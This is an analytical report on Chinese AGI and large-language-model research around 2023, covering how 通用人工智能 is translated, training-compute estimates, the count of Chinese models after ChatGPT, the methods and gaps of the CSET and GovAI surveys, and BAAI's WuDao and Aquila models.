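# AGI research in China around 2023: the laboratories and what is publicly known about them

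## General AI in China by 2023: the terms and the technical background

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. By 2023 a few dozen Chinese research institutes, companies and university groups either named general AI as their goal or were building the large language models that many researchers took to be a route to it. Some answered to the state, some belonged to internet companies with hundreds of millions of users, and a few were only months old. They disclosed their work unevenly. A laboratory might announce a model's size but not the data or chips used to train it. Laboratories' statements of purpose also often relied on a Chinese expression that translators render in more than one way.

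### What 通用人工智能 means

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng). 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose" and 人工智能 is the ordinary word for artificial intelligence, so the literal translation is "general artificial intelligence". In the English term, "general" modifies only "intelligence", so AGI means an artificial version of general intelligence, of which human intelligence is the familiar example. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) gives the common English sense, the theoretical point at which AI can match or outperform people on most cognitive tasks.

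Hannas, Chang and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, relied heavily on this difference in word order in *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022). They objected to the term "AGI" because its usual definitions, and tests such as the Turing Test, compare machines with people. In their view, the Chinese expression does not make that comparison. From hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that it refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might be less able than people, about as able, or more able in some or all domains. Part of their evidence was the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), in which "general" comes before "artificial" in English too.

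The history of the term weakens the argument from grammar. Two of the same researchers, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, recounted that history in an interview with Kuo, in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*. Ben Goertzel popularised "AGI" in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order but had stayed with "AGI" because he feared that people would misconstrue the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang now held that Chinese writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. BIGAI (北京通用人工智能研究院) does something similar in its Chinese-language brochure, *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), which gives "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" as international academia's name for 通用人工智能.

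CSET's publications interpret the Chinese term for general AI in different ways. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, a CSET study of papers from 2018 to 2022, treats "broadly capable" AI and AGI as the same thing. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, January 2025) defines general AI as the state in which computers match or exceed human skill at most or all tasks. In a note to its translation of Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, CSET defended "general purpose AI" on the ground that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. Even people who have read many of these documents disagree, probably because the documents themselves use the term differently.

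Chinese writers use "general AI" for products that already exist. The foreword to *人工智能大模型国内外最新进展、趋势研判及有关建议*, an October 2023 issue from the state think tank 赛迪研究院 (CCID), names ChatGPT as the leading example of "general AI large models". Later in the same paragraph, it presents large models as an emerging path towards general AI, which makes general AI something still to come. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, found a similar blend in the Beijing city government's 2023 measures, which have "general artificial intelligence" in their title but deal largely with computing power and data for large models. Heide also cites a definition from the state-run *Economic Daily* that does not use humans as the standard: "an AI system with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability".

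Other speakers set a much higher standard. Hannas and colleagues reported in 2022 that Zhou Jingren, who ran a laboratory at Alibaba's research academy, wanted to bring its largest model to "a level close to human beings" on the way to general AI. Zhu Songchun, BIGAI's director, set three requirements in his interview with Yuan: the system must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, must notice for itself what needs doing in a scene, and must make decisions based on its own values, not passively from data. A chatbot that only responds to questions, however well, does not meet the second requirement.

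People within a single company may not agree on what AGI means. According to Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Chinese companies' public remarks about AGI often reflect the speaker's personal view, and Zhu has complained that most people use the term to raise money. Liu concluded in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* that technical writing also has no consistent definition of general AI and no consistent way to measure it.

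A Chinese organisation's statement that it is pursuing 通用人工智能 is weak evidence about its ambitions. The term could mean a versatile chatbot, a robot that copes with an unfamiliar room, or a machine equal to a person, and only the work described alongside it can narrow this down. English readers seldom see the ambiguity because the translator has already resolved it. For the Politburo's April 2023 sentence on the subject, The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) has "artificial general intelligence", while Heide's version has "general artificial intelligence". "General AI" is safer where the context leaves the level open, and "AGI" fits where a speaker plainly means human level or beyond.

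### Models, tokens and training compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or parts of words (in Chinese, often one or two characters), and the model computes a probability for each possible next one from the tokens before it. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. In training, software runs the network on existing text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Developers repeat this over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. They then usually train the model further on sample conversations and human ratings to turn it into a chatbot. Multimodal models extend the method to images, sound or video.

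The cost of training depends on both the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Running one token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards, to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many, 4N. The training compute C for the whole run is therefore roughly

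C ≈ 6 × N × D

in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI published in 2020 and which Chinese laboratories long used as their point of comparison, had 175 billion parameters and saw 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Some laboratories measure training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a petaFLOP/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The estimate for GPT-3 is about 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days, which would take a little over five weeks on a cluster that sustained 100 petaFLOP/s. The cluster's rated speed would have to be higher, because chips in a real training run reach only part of their rated speed. The formula is also approximate, since it leaves out some smaller operations within the network, and it covers only the successful run, not earlier experiments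 and failed attempts.

Parameter counts made headlines more often than token counts did, but they are a poor measure of compute on their own. A dense model with 50% more parameters than GPT-3, trained on a third as many tokens, would have taken half the compute. When a laboratory published only its model's parameter count, outsiders had to guess the token count and the compute.

The headline parameter count is even more misleading for a mixture-of-experts model. Such a network contains many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. N in the compute formula is then the number of parameters active on each token. Training a model with one trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token, a twentieth of the 6 × 10¹² needed for a dense model of the same total size. The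 inactive parameters still take up memory, but they can add to what the model stores, so the design has real advantages. However, the announcement of a trillion-parameter model of this kind does not mean that training it took several times as much compute as training GPT-3.

### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Chinese organisations had already been training large models for two years or more, but according to Colville's *Hundred Model War*, ChatGPT's popularity with Chinese users pushed businesses to release their own chatbots. Entrepreneurs soon called the result 百模大战, the "war of a hundred models", and expected ruthless competition to leave a few survivors. The search company Baidu announced its ERNIE Bot in March 2023 and the start-up Baichuan released its first model in June, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by MERICS, a Berlin institute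 for China studies. KrASIA's *China’s Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* reports that the facial-recognition firm SenseTime followed Baidu in April and the speech-recognition firm iFlytek did so in May. Regulators issued final rules in July that required a review of public chatbots, and approved the first batch in August.

Journalists and officials summed up the rush in counts of "large models", which can be mistaken for annual figures. The best documented count came in May 2023 from the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry, and gave a running total of 79 Chinese models. Li and Baptista, in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, break this down by year: 2 in 2020, 30 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 19 so far in 2023, against 11, 30, 37 and 18 for the United States. The figure of "more than 80" that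 circulated in August was also a running total. Cheng (2023), in *Catching up, eyeing edge in chatbot niches*, attributes it to the Internet Society of China.

The institute counted models with more than one billion parameters, a low threshold given that GPT-3 had 175 billion. Most were language models. Cheng (2023), in *China making headway in large-scale AI models*, adds that multimodal models came second and that there were a few for vision and speech. The phrase "large language models", used in many headlines, was therefore not quite accurate. About half of the models were open source, and universities and research institutes released most of these, according to 郜 (2023) in the Shanghai newspaper *Xinmin Evening News*.

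Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reported that CCID's consulting arm counted some 130 models between 2019 and July 2023, 64 of them launched in the first seven months of 2023. That leaves about 66 up to the end of 2022, close to the science ministry institute's 60. The two counts diverge only in 2023, which suggests that much of the gap reflects a real surge in June and July, though looser counting of new models may have added to it. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the brokerage CLSA also counted at least 130 by September, 40 per cent of the world total, excluding dozens of "industry-specific" models. Reuters' *Baidu CEO says more than 70 large AI language models released in China* (2023) gives the figure cited that month by Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, which used the same one-billion-parameter minimum as the May count of 79.

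None of these totals measures capability. A small model adapted from someone else's published code counts the same as a system that took months to train on thousands of chips. TMTPost's *A Brief Competitive Landscape Analysis of Chinese AI Big Models* (2023) notes that the makers included education companies and financial institutions. Official approvals give a narrower figure. Zee Business' *China approves over 40 AI models for public use* counts just over 40 models cleared in about six months to January 2024. Colville writes that in March 2024, when the total was heading past 300, government statisticians judged only about 100 Chinese models substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. The total had reached 1,509 by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao,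 2023) is more useful for judging what laboratories could do, because it reviews the capabilities of 26 Chinese models individually.

### Four kinds of organisation

KrASIA sorted the developers of 2023 into internet companies, computer-vision firms and new start-ups. That works for the commercial market but leaves out the public laboratories, several of which had trained large models well before ChatGPT. The laboratories and companies can be divided into four kinds by who controls and pays for their work. State-backed institutes depend on national, provincial or city governments, even if some have some of the freedom of a company. University groups publish academic research, and their members set up spin-off companies to develop the results. Large technology companies can fund research from their other businesses and own much of the computing power they need. Start-ups have to find investors,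 and most of the well-known ones date from around the time of ChatGPT.

These categories overlap. Professors direct several of the state institutes, a spin-off that raises venture capital looks much like any other start-up, and according to MERICS, Alibaba had invested in five of the leading young companies by March 2024. The dates below are for the parent organisation. Alibaba and Tencent set up their dedicated AI laboratories much later, in 2017 and 2016 respectively.

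| Kind | Organisation | City | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed institute | CAS Institute of Automation | Beijing | 1956 |
| State-backed institute | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing | 2018 |
| State-backed institute | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Shenzhen | 2018 |
| State-backed institute | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Beijing | 2020 |
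| State-backed institute | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | 2020 |
| University | Tsinghua University | Beijing | 1911 |
| University spin-off | Zhipu AI | Beijing | 2019 |
| Large technology company | Huawei | Shenzhen | 1987 |
| Large technology company | Tencent | Shenzhen | 1998 |
| Large technology company | Alibaba | Hangzhou | 1999 |
| Large technology company | Baidu | Beijing | 2000 |
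| Large technology company | ByteDance | Beijing | 2012 |
| Start-up | MiniMax | Shanghai | 2021 |
| Start-up | Moonshot AI | Beijing | 2023 |
| Start-up | Baichuan | Beijing | 2023 |
| Start-up | 01.AI | Beijing | 2023 |
| Start-up | DeepSeek | Hangzhou | 2023 |

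## How outside researchers identified the laboratories

Between July 2022 and July 2023, research centres in Washington and Oxford published three English-language surveys of Chinese work on general AI and large models. Hannas and colleagues listed organisations that had declared an interest in general AI. In a July 2023 CSET study, most of the same team then searched scientific papers for general AI research. Ding and Xiao examined large models and recorded who had built them. The surveys identify partly different organisations, and none features ByteDance or the Shanghai AI Laboratory prominently.

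### Lists based on stated intent

Hannas and colleagues wanted the United States to have a system to warn of Chinese progress towards general AI, which would need an inventory of organisations to watch. They called their inventory a "seed list" and said it was not exhaustive. Their criteria were professional status, accomplishments, published research, and declarations of intent in Chinese internet sources they judged reliable. They gave no weights or thresholds, so an outsider cannot reconstruct why a particular organisation was included or left out.

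The researchers grouped the organisations by research approach. One list covers computational methods, mainly machine learning with large amounts of data and computing power. Another covers brain-inspired research, which ranges from algorithms that borrow from neuroscience to detailed maps of the connections between neurons.

| Computational methods | Brain-inspired methods |
|---|---|
| Baidu Research | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) |
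| Alibaba's DAMO Academy | State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Neuroscience and Learning, Beijing Normal University |
| Tencent AI Lab | Chinese Institute for Brain Research |
| Huawei | State Key Laboratory of Brain and Cognitive Science |
| JD Research Institute | CAS Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Institute of Science and Technology for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, Fudan University |
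| Horizon Robotics | Center for Brain-like Computing and Machine Intelligence, Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-inspired Intelligence |
| CAS Institute of Automation | National Engineering Laboratory for Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology and Application |
| Bohai University | HUST-Suzhou Institute for Brainsmatics |

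Ten more entries cover chips that imitate neurons, as well as brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a machine and might one day enhance human thinking. These ten include two Tsinghua University laboratories and the CAS Institute of Automation, which is listed for the second time, so the 30 entries represent 29 organisations.

Neither list of ten includes Zhipu AI, ByteDance or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, although all three existed by 2020. Zhipu was within weeks of releasing the large language model GLM-130B with Tsinghua.

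The researchers seem to have relied heavily on whether an organisation said it was working on general AI. They looked for a stated link between general AI and China's four best-known computer-vision companies, including SenseTime, but could not establish one. None of the four was listed, although the researchers knew that SenseTime had worked on networks with very large parameter counts since 2017. Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for smart vehicles, qualified through a small "General AI Lab" in Silicon Valley whose job advertisements named AGI as its mission. Bohai University, in north-east China, was included largely because of Liu Kai, a lecturer in its education college who helped to organise the country's annual AGI conferences. It appears alongside Baidu, which by then had a model with 260 billion parameters. Inclusion is therefore weak evidence of an organisation's technical ability.

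The headings can also be misleading. Many organisations worked on more than one route, and the authors filed each under the one they thought described it best. They put BAAI under brain-inspired research, though it was best known for its WuDao large models. They put BIGAI under computational methods, which they describe as "big data" approaches, though they also note that its director favoured learning from small amounts of data.

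In May 2021 the CAS Institute of Automation, Huawei and a development zone in Wuhan announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" for the city, and a large AI computing centre opened there the same month. Hannas and colleagues acknowledged that they had noticed neither at the time. They had earlier seen that two researchers at a Wuhan university held state science grants of about $10.2 million and $2.8 million, when similar projects averaged less than $120,000, but had treated these as outliers. Their survey relied on declarations, but it missed the explicit one in Wuhan because nobody was systematically watching cities outside the main eastern centres.

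Their example of a success, Xiamen University, shows how little evidence could be enough to identify a laboratory. An earlier survey of AGI projects had dropped the university after its best-known AGI researcher retired. Targeted searches found a revived AI institute, joint papers with large technology companies and several remarks by staff about AGI. The authors acknowledged that they had not found an active AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference".

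For later monitoring, they compiled a list of Chinese and English keywords. It has entries for mind uploading and brain transplants but none for language models or pre-training, the first stage of training them. The list also has mistakes. The Chinese term for "architecture search", an automated way of designing neural networks, uses the word for buildings. The list also includes "relative strength index", a stock-market indicator, presumably because its abbreviation, RSI, also stands for recursive self-improvement. They called the list a first attempt and drew on it in their next study.

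### A hand-picked collection of papers

For the 2023 study, CSET's team added Max Riesenhuber, a neuroscientist at Georgetown. It set out to test whether Chinese scientists were doing the research that their institutions' statements implied. The team assumed that modelling human cognition would lead to more capable AI, and named a dozen areas of research that might remove what it called "bottlenecks". Among them were memory, reasoning, embodiment, artificial emotion and brain-like hardware. It then collected papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, in several rounds:

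1. The researchers ran Chinese and English search terms for each area through CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic journals, other scholarly collections and the open internet.
2. They removed pure neuroscience and most routine applications, such as self-driving cars and facial recognition, which ran to thousands of papers.
3. They scored the remaining papers. A subject expert's approval earned two points, and the journal's rank, the funding body, citations and downloads could earn one each. About a third of the papers reached the required three points.
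4. They looked for other work by the authors of those high-scoring papers. This added some 130 papers and brought the collection to 506.
5. They searched again, using the names of leading scientists from earlier CSET research, state funding codes, the websites of AI institutes, and selected English-language journals and conferences. After more pruning they had 850 papers.

The team usually recorded three authors for each paper, giving priority to the first, corresponding and last. This produced 1,760 names, only 245 of which appear on two or more papers. CSET took the total as evidence of a broad talent base, but some of the 1,500 or so people who appear only once may have worked mainly on other subjects. The count is also approximate because Chinese names are ambiguous in the Latin alphabet, and the team could not establish the Chinese characters for 30 per cent of first authors in English-language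 publications.

Peking University had the most papers, 153, followed by the CAS Institute of Automation with 152 and Tsinghua with 139. The University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had 104 and Zhejiang University 61. BIGAI, founded in 2020, already had 39. No company was among the twelve most prolific of the 370 Chinese institutions.

CSET then checked the twenty organisations on the two lists of ten from 2022. Seventeen appeared in the collection, averaging 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. Horizon Robotics was missing, as were two brain-science centres that used AI only in a supporting role in their papers. The team concluded that the result supported its earlier choices.

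This confirmation is weaker than it looks because the later searches used scientists whom CSET had already identified and papers featured on institutes' own websites, which favoured organisations the team already knew. Two of the English-language journals it searched were published by the CAS Institute of Automation. The average also depends heavily on that institute. Seventeen organisations averaging 25.2 papers make a total of about 428, and if the average uses the same counts as the published ranking, the institute supplied 152 of them. The other sixteen would then average about 17, still well above 3.9. Only two of the twelve most prolific institutions, the CAS Institute of Automation and BIGAI, had been on either list of ten, and top-ranked Peking University was not one of them.

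The best-known number in the study is the share of papers from five Beijing institutions: "587, or 70 percent". The 587 is simply the sum of their separate counts:

153 + 152 + 139 + 104 + 39 = 587

That sum is 69 per cent of 850. But it counts a paper twice if the paper lists both Peking University and BIGAI, and such papers were probably common. The team recorded up to two affiliations per author, and several of the most prolific authors held two posts. Xu Bo, for example, was both director of the CAS Institute of Automation and dean of AI at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If every paper from that university also listed the institute, the total would fall to 483, or 57 per cent. The study therefore does not establish Beijing's share, though the city may well have been the main centre.

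The collection also cannot show how much Chinese AI research aimed at general AI, because the team chose papers for their relevance and said that they did not represent Chinese AI research as a whole. The team still concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were "genuine". The papers do show that Chinese scientists worked on every topic that the team considered a precursor to AGI. They are weaker evidence of motive, since a researcher can study learning from few examples without any interest in general AI, and the study did not compare China with other countries. The clearest evidence of motive is a set of 61 papers that discuss AGI directly without tackling one of the specific problems.

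The authors acknowledged several limitations. Countries do not usually publish strategic research, and the team could not read Chinese theses in full or follow up every bibliography. Other researchers could inspect the collection but not reproduce the expert judgements behind it. The team also left out brain-computer interfaces and acknowledged that modelling human cognition might not be the quickest or most likely way to AGI. It wrote that large language models were "not a specific focus of this study". By July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, that was a serious gap for anyone who wanted to know which laboratories mattered.

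### A survey of 26 large models

Ding and Xiao, political scientists who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, focused mainly on language models. They studied 26 Chinese models released between December 2020 and November 2022, including some that produced images or video. They read the developers' papers and announcements, interviewed researchers at leading laboratories, and followed discussion in the Chinese press, on the messaging service WeChat and on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. They meant to include the most significant models by parameter count and training compute, but applied the rule loosely. For example, they included ConSERT, which had 345 million parameters and took a few minutes to train on a single chip.

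They judged from size and test results that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the Western state of the art. Several Chinese models had more parameters than GPT-3 within about a year and a half of its announcement. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, a set of English-language comprehension tasks, and the developers of two Chinese image generators reported better results than OpenAI's DALL-E.

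Neither argument is conclusive. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters, but its developers stopped training after 40 billion tokens, and Ding and Xiao put its compute at 796 petaFLOP/s-days, little more than a fifth of GPT-3's. They cited this as evidence that a shortage of computing power limited some models. The test results came largely from the developers' own papers, and many comparisons were with American models from 2020 or early 2021. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a month before the survey came out, which was too late for it to be included in the comparison.

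Ding and Xiao also found that some Chinese models had matched or surpassed GPT-3 in training compute. They gave two examples: Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, with 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 3,634. In operations, the figure for Titan is

3,634 × (8.64 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

which is almost exactly the total for GPT-3. Their table of models gives Titan only 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, smaller by a factor of about 7.5. On that figure, Titan used about 13 per cent of GPT-3's compute and is no longer an example of a Chinese model that matched it.

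The larger figure fits better with an estimate by Baidu's researchers that training on 2,048 of Nvidia's V100 chips would take 28 days. Each chip would have to average about 63 trillion operations per second to reach the larger figure in that time, which is roughly half its rated maximum. The table's figure would require only about 8.5 trillion, or 7 per cent of the maximum, which is very low for a large training run. This does not prove the larger figure, because the real training also used Huawei chips. The number of training tokens would help to decide, since by the usual formula the larger figure implies about 200 billion tokens and the smaller one about 27 billion.

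Other entries in the table also need checking, so a ranking of Chinese laboratories taken straight from it would be unreliable. The table gives the earlier ERNIE 3.0 a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the same row lists 10 billion parameters and 375 billion tokens, which imply about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The finding about GPT-3 still holds, because both of the survey's figures for Yuan 1.0 exceed GPT-3's total.

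The evidence on chips is firmer. The table lists Nvidia chips for 16 of the 26 models and only Chinese hardware for three: PanGu-α, the CAS Institute of Automation's Zidong Taichu, and BaGuaLu, which ran on a Sunway supercomputer. It does not identify a chip maker for the other seven, so a few more models may have used Chinese hardware. Even so, most of the 26 used Nvidia chips, and most came out before the US export controls of October 2022.

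On state support, Ding and Xiao singled out BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab (founded in 2017 by the provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba). Chinese governments had traditionally paid for research through grants from the national science foundation. These laboratories instead brought together money, staff and computing power, and often helped build the models directly. Ding and Xiao called this a "big science" approach and thought it might suit large models better, because such models cost so much to train. They also thought the Chinese state played a much more prominent part in AI than Western governments did.

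They also challenged a common belief that Chinese developers ignored ethics. They found that 12 of the 26 papers or announcements discussed bias, misuse, environmental costs or similar problems, but warned against taking such passages at face value. When they applied for access to four model services, Inspur and the developers of GLM-130B asked for the applicant's background and intended use, while Baidu and BAAI's WuDao platform had no comparable screening. Much of the discussion reflected national rivalry. Companies advertised their use of Chinese chips and software, and a BAAI expert warned that OpenAI's refusal to offer GPT-3 in China could become a "technological blockade".

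### What each method could detect

The table compares the main results of the surveys. A "no" in the papers column means that the organisation was not among the twelve most prolific, though it may still have published some of the 850 papers.

| Organisation | On a list of ten (2022) | Top twelve for papers (2018–2022) | Developer of a sampled model (2020–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS Institute of Automation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
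| BIGAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| BAAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Baidu | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | Yes |
| Huawei | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tencent | Yes | No | No |
| Peking University | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tsinghua University | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | No | No | Yes |
| Inspur | No | No | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | No | No |
| ByteDance | No | No | No |
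| MiniMax | No | No | No |

Searching for declarations about general AI identified BIGAI and Tencent, which were missing from a survey of large models. This method could also find an organisation before it had built anything, but it depended on who chose to talk about general AI and could not distinguish a serious programme from publicity. For example, Hannas and colleagues reported that Alibaba had presented its ten-trillion-parameter M6 model as the world's largest, but Ding and Xiao put the model's training compute at 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2 per cent of GPT-3's.

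Counting papers worked best for universities and state institutes, whose researchers have reason to publish. It could show who worked with whom and on which problems, but it could miss a company that trained an important model and published little about it. A search that started from models identified Zhipu and Inspur, whether or not they had declared an interest in AGI, and let researchers check the models' size, hardware and compute. It missed laboratories that had not yet released or announced anything.

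None of the methods could measure an organisation's stock of chips, unpublished data or unreleased models. Interviews might have helped with these, but Ding and Xiao did not attribute any of their findings to a particular interview. The evidence in all three surveys ended by early 2023, too early to cover Moonshot AI, Baichuan, 01.AI or DeepSeek.

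## Two state-backed institutes building large models: BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

CSET and GovAI both treated the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) as a leading Chinese laboratory, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory hardly appeared in their surveys. By mid-2023 both institutes were building large language models with government money. BAAI was best known abroad for a giant model it had barely documented. The Shanghai laboratory wrote a much fuller report on its own large model but did not release the model.

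### BAAI's sponsors and aims

BAAI, also known by its short Chinese name, Zhiyuan, opened in November 2018 as a non-profit institute. According to Ding and Xiao, its sponsors were the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Beijing city government and the city's Communist Party committee. The institute brought together scholars from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and senior figures from Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance. It was meant to be a place where researchers could do basic science and turn it into products.

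Huang Tiejun, who headed BAAI from the start, was also vice-dean of Peking University's AI institute. Zhang Hongjiang, who later became BAAI's chairman, had been chief technology officer of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Tang Jie of Tsinghua University was BAAI's vice director of academics and often acted as spokesman for its large models.

BAAI's declared aims went well beyond language models. Hannas and colleagues reported that it wanted to combine neuroscience, cognitive science and information science to work toward "strong artificial intelligence" and "super-brain" systems, which helps to explain why they listed it under brain-inspired research. Ding and Xiao thought BAAI was probably China's most ambitious initiative with AGI as an explicit goal.

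In 2019 BAAI brought together universities and an industry body to draw up the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuing research on the dangers of AGI and superintelligence. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the principles as partly about making AI more controllable.

### WuDao 2.0: one headline, several models

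BAAI gave the name WuDao (悟道) to a programme of large models. It launched WuDao 1.0 in March 2021, and Ding and Xiao list the main models as having between 1 billion and 11.3 billion parameters. GPT-3 was already about fifteen times the size of the largest of these. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) calls WuDao 1.0 the world's largest model of its time, but that description probably fits its successor.

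BAAI announced WuDao 2.0 at its annual forum in June 2021 and gave its size as 1.75 trillion parameters. The state-run Global Times reported that this beat the record of 1.6 trillion held by Google's Switch Transformer. Western coverage was just as enthusiastic, with Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* presenting WuDao 2.0 as a single system, ten times the size of GPT-3, that could apparently do everything GPT-3 could and more. Tang told the forum that WuDao was meant to make machines think like humans and pass the Turing test. He was more modest in an article published by Tsinghua University, where he explained that WuDao reproduces statistical patterns in text, images and video.

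When Ding and Xiao looked into the release, they found a family of separate models. These are the members they named, with the size of the largest version of each in their table:

| Model | What it did | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CPM-2 (Wen Yuan 2.0) | Chinese and English text | 198 billion, mixture of experts |
| M6, from Alibaba and Tsinghua | Images and text | 100 billion, mixture of experts |
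| BriVL 2.0 (WenLan 2.0) | Linking images with text | 5.3 billion |
| CogView | Generating images from text | 4 billion |

Together these models have about 307 billion parameters, less than a fifth of the advertised figure, which referred to another model. In 2022 Tsinghua's KEG research group said on the project page for its next language model, *GLM-130B*, that it had built the 1.75-trillion-parameter WuDao model the year before. The group described that model as a sparse network with 480 experts.

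The largest model therefore seems to have existed, but Ding and Xiao could find no paper that clearly described it. They also warned that WuDao 2.0's scores might not be comparable with GPT-3's on some tests, because the developers may have worded their prompts differently. Hannas and colleagues nevertheless described WuDao 2.0 in July 2022 as one multimodal model "comparable to GPT-3". That may have been true of some models in the family on some tasks, but readers could not check it for the largest model because there was no published account of its training or testing.

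The 480 experts also show how little the parameter count reveals about ability. Suppose that almost all of the parameters were in the experts and that the network sent each token to just one of them. The number of parameters at work on each token would then be about

(1.75 × 10¹²) ÷ 480 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁹

or 3.6 billion, plus any that all tokens share. With two experts per token it would be about 7.3 billion, against 175 billion for GPT-3. On these assumptions, the larger model would have done far less computation for each word.

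An expert also learns only from the tokens routed to it. If the developers had used 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, and the network had sent each token to one expert and spread them evenly, every expert would have seen about 625 million tokens. That is roughly one token for every six parameters, whereas GPT-3 had nearly two tokens per parameter. A network can have too little training to make use of a large capacity. The real WuDao may have had more data or a different routing scheme, and a well-trained mixture of experts can outperform a dense model that uses the same amount of computation to run. Determining whether WuDao did so would require its token count, details of its routing and careful tests.

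WuDao produced data and software that other researchers could use. BAAI released WuDaoCorpora, a text collection with 2.3 terabytes of cleaned Chinese and 300 gigabytes of English. FastMoE, the software for training WuDao 2.0, was open source and described in its own paper. Zeta Alpha's *FastMoE and Wu Dao 2.0* (2021), which introduces an interview with two of that paper's authors, cautions that a parameter count is not a success in itself but treats the engineering as a real advance.

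Competition to build the largest model soon faded. Ding and Xiao attribute this to Chinchilla, a 2022 model from Google's DeepMind whose developers showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. BAAI still helped to build an even larger mixture-of-experts model, BaGuaLu, in spring 2022. But the GLM-130B team, also supported by BAAI, chose a dense model with less than a thirteenth as many parameters as the largest WuDao model.

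### The plagiarism case

BAAI's reputation suffered in April 2022, when readers found plagiarised text in more than ten sections of a literature review, *A Roadmap for Big Model*. The review had nearly a hundred listed authors and covered the technology and uses of large models in about 200 pages. Ding and Xiao thought it was probably a response to a similar survey that Stanford researchers had published in August 2021.

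Journalists suspected that senior researchers had left the writing to graduate students, with as little as a week for a whole section. Ding and Xiao took the case as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate large groups and check their work, under the same pressure to publish that other top laboratories face. The public entry for *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) shows that Sha Yuan withdrew the paper in response on 20 April, 25 days after its submission. The copied passages were in a survey of other people's research, so they do not cast doubt on the test results of BAAI's own models. They do suggest that a survey with many distinguished authors could be submitted without anyone having read all of it.

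### BAAI in 2023: Aquila and the June conference

BAAI launched WuDao 3.0 at its conference in Beijing on 9–11 June 2023. It was again a collection, which included an image generator, Emu, and the Aquila language models, with versions for general text, chat and computer code. China Policy also lists FlagEval, a system for testing models.

BAAI released the Aquila models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. It claimed they were the first open-source large language models to combine commercial licensing with compliance with local data requirements. China Policy was sceptical of the compliance claim because BAAI had not specified which requirements it meant. The project's GitHub page listed ordinary internet sources such as Wikipedia and code repositories, and it was doubtful whether these would satisfy the rules Chinese regulators were then proposing for generative AI.

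The training data was not open, though BAAI promised to give further details later in June. At launch, outsiders could download and run the "open source" models, but they could not reproduce them or search the data for test questions. They could still test BAAI's claims about Aquila on the model itself, instead of relying on an announcement as in 2021.

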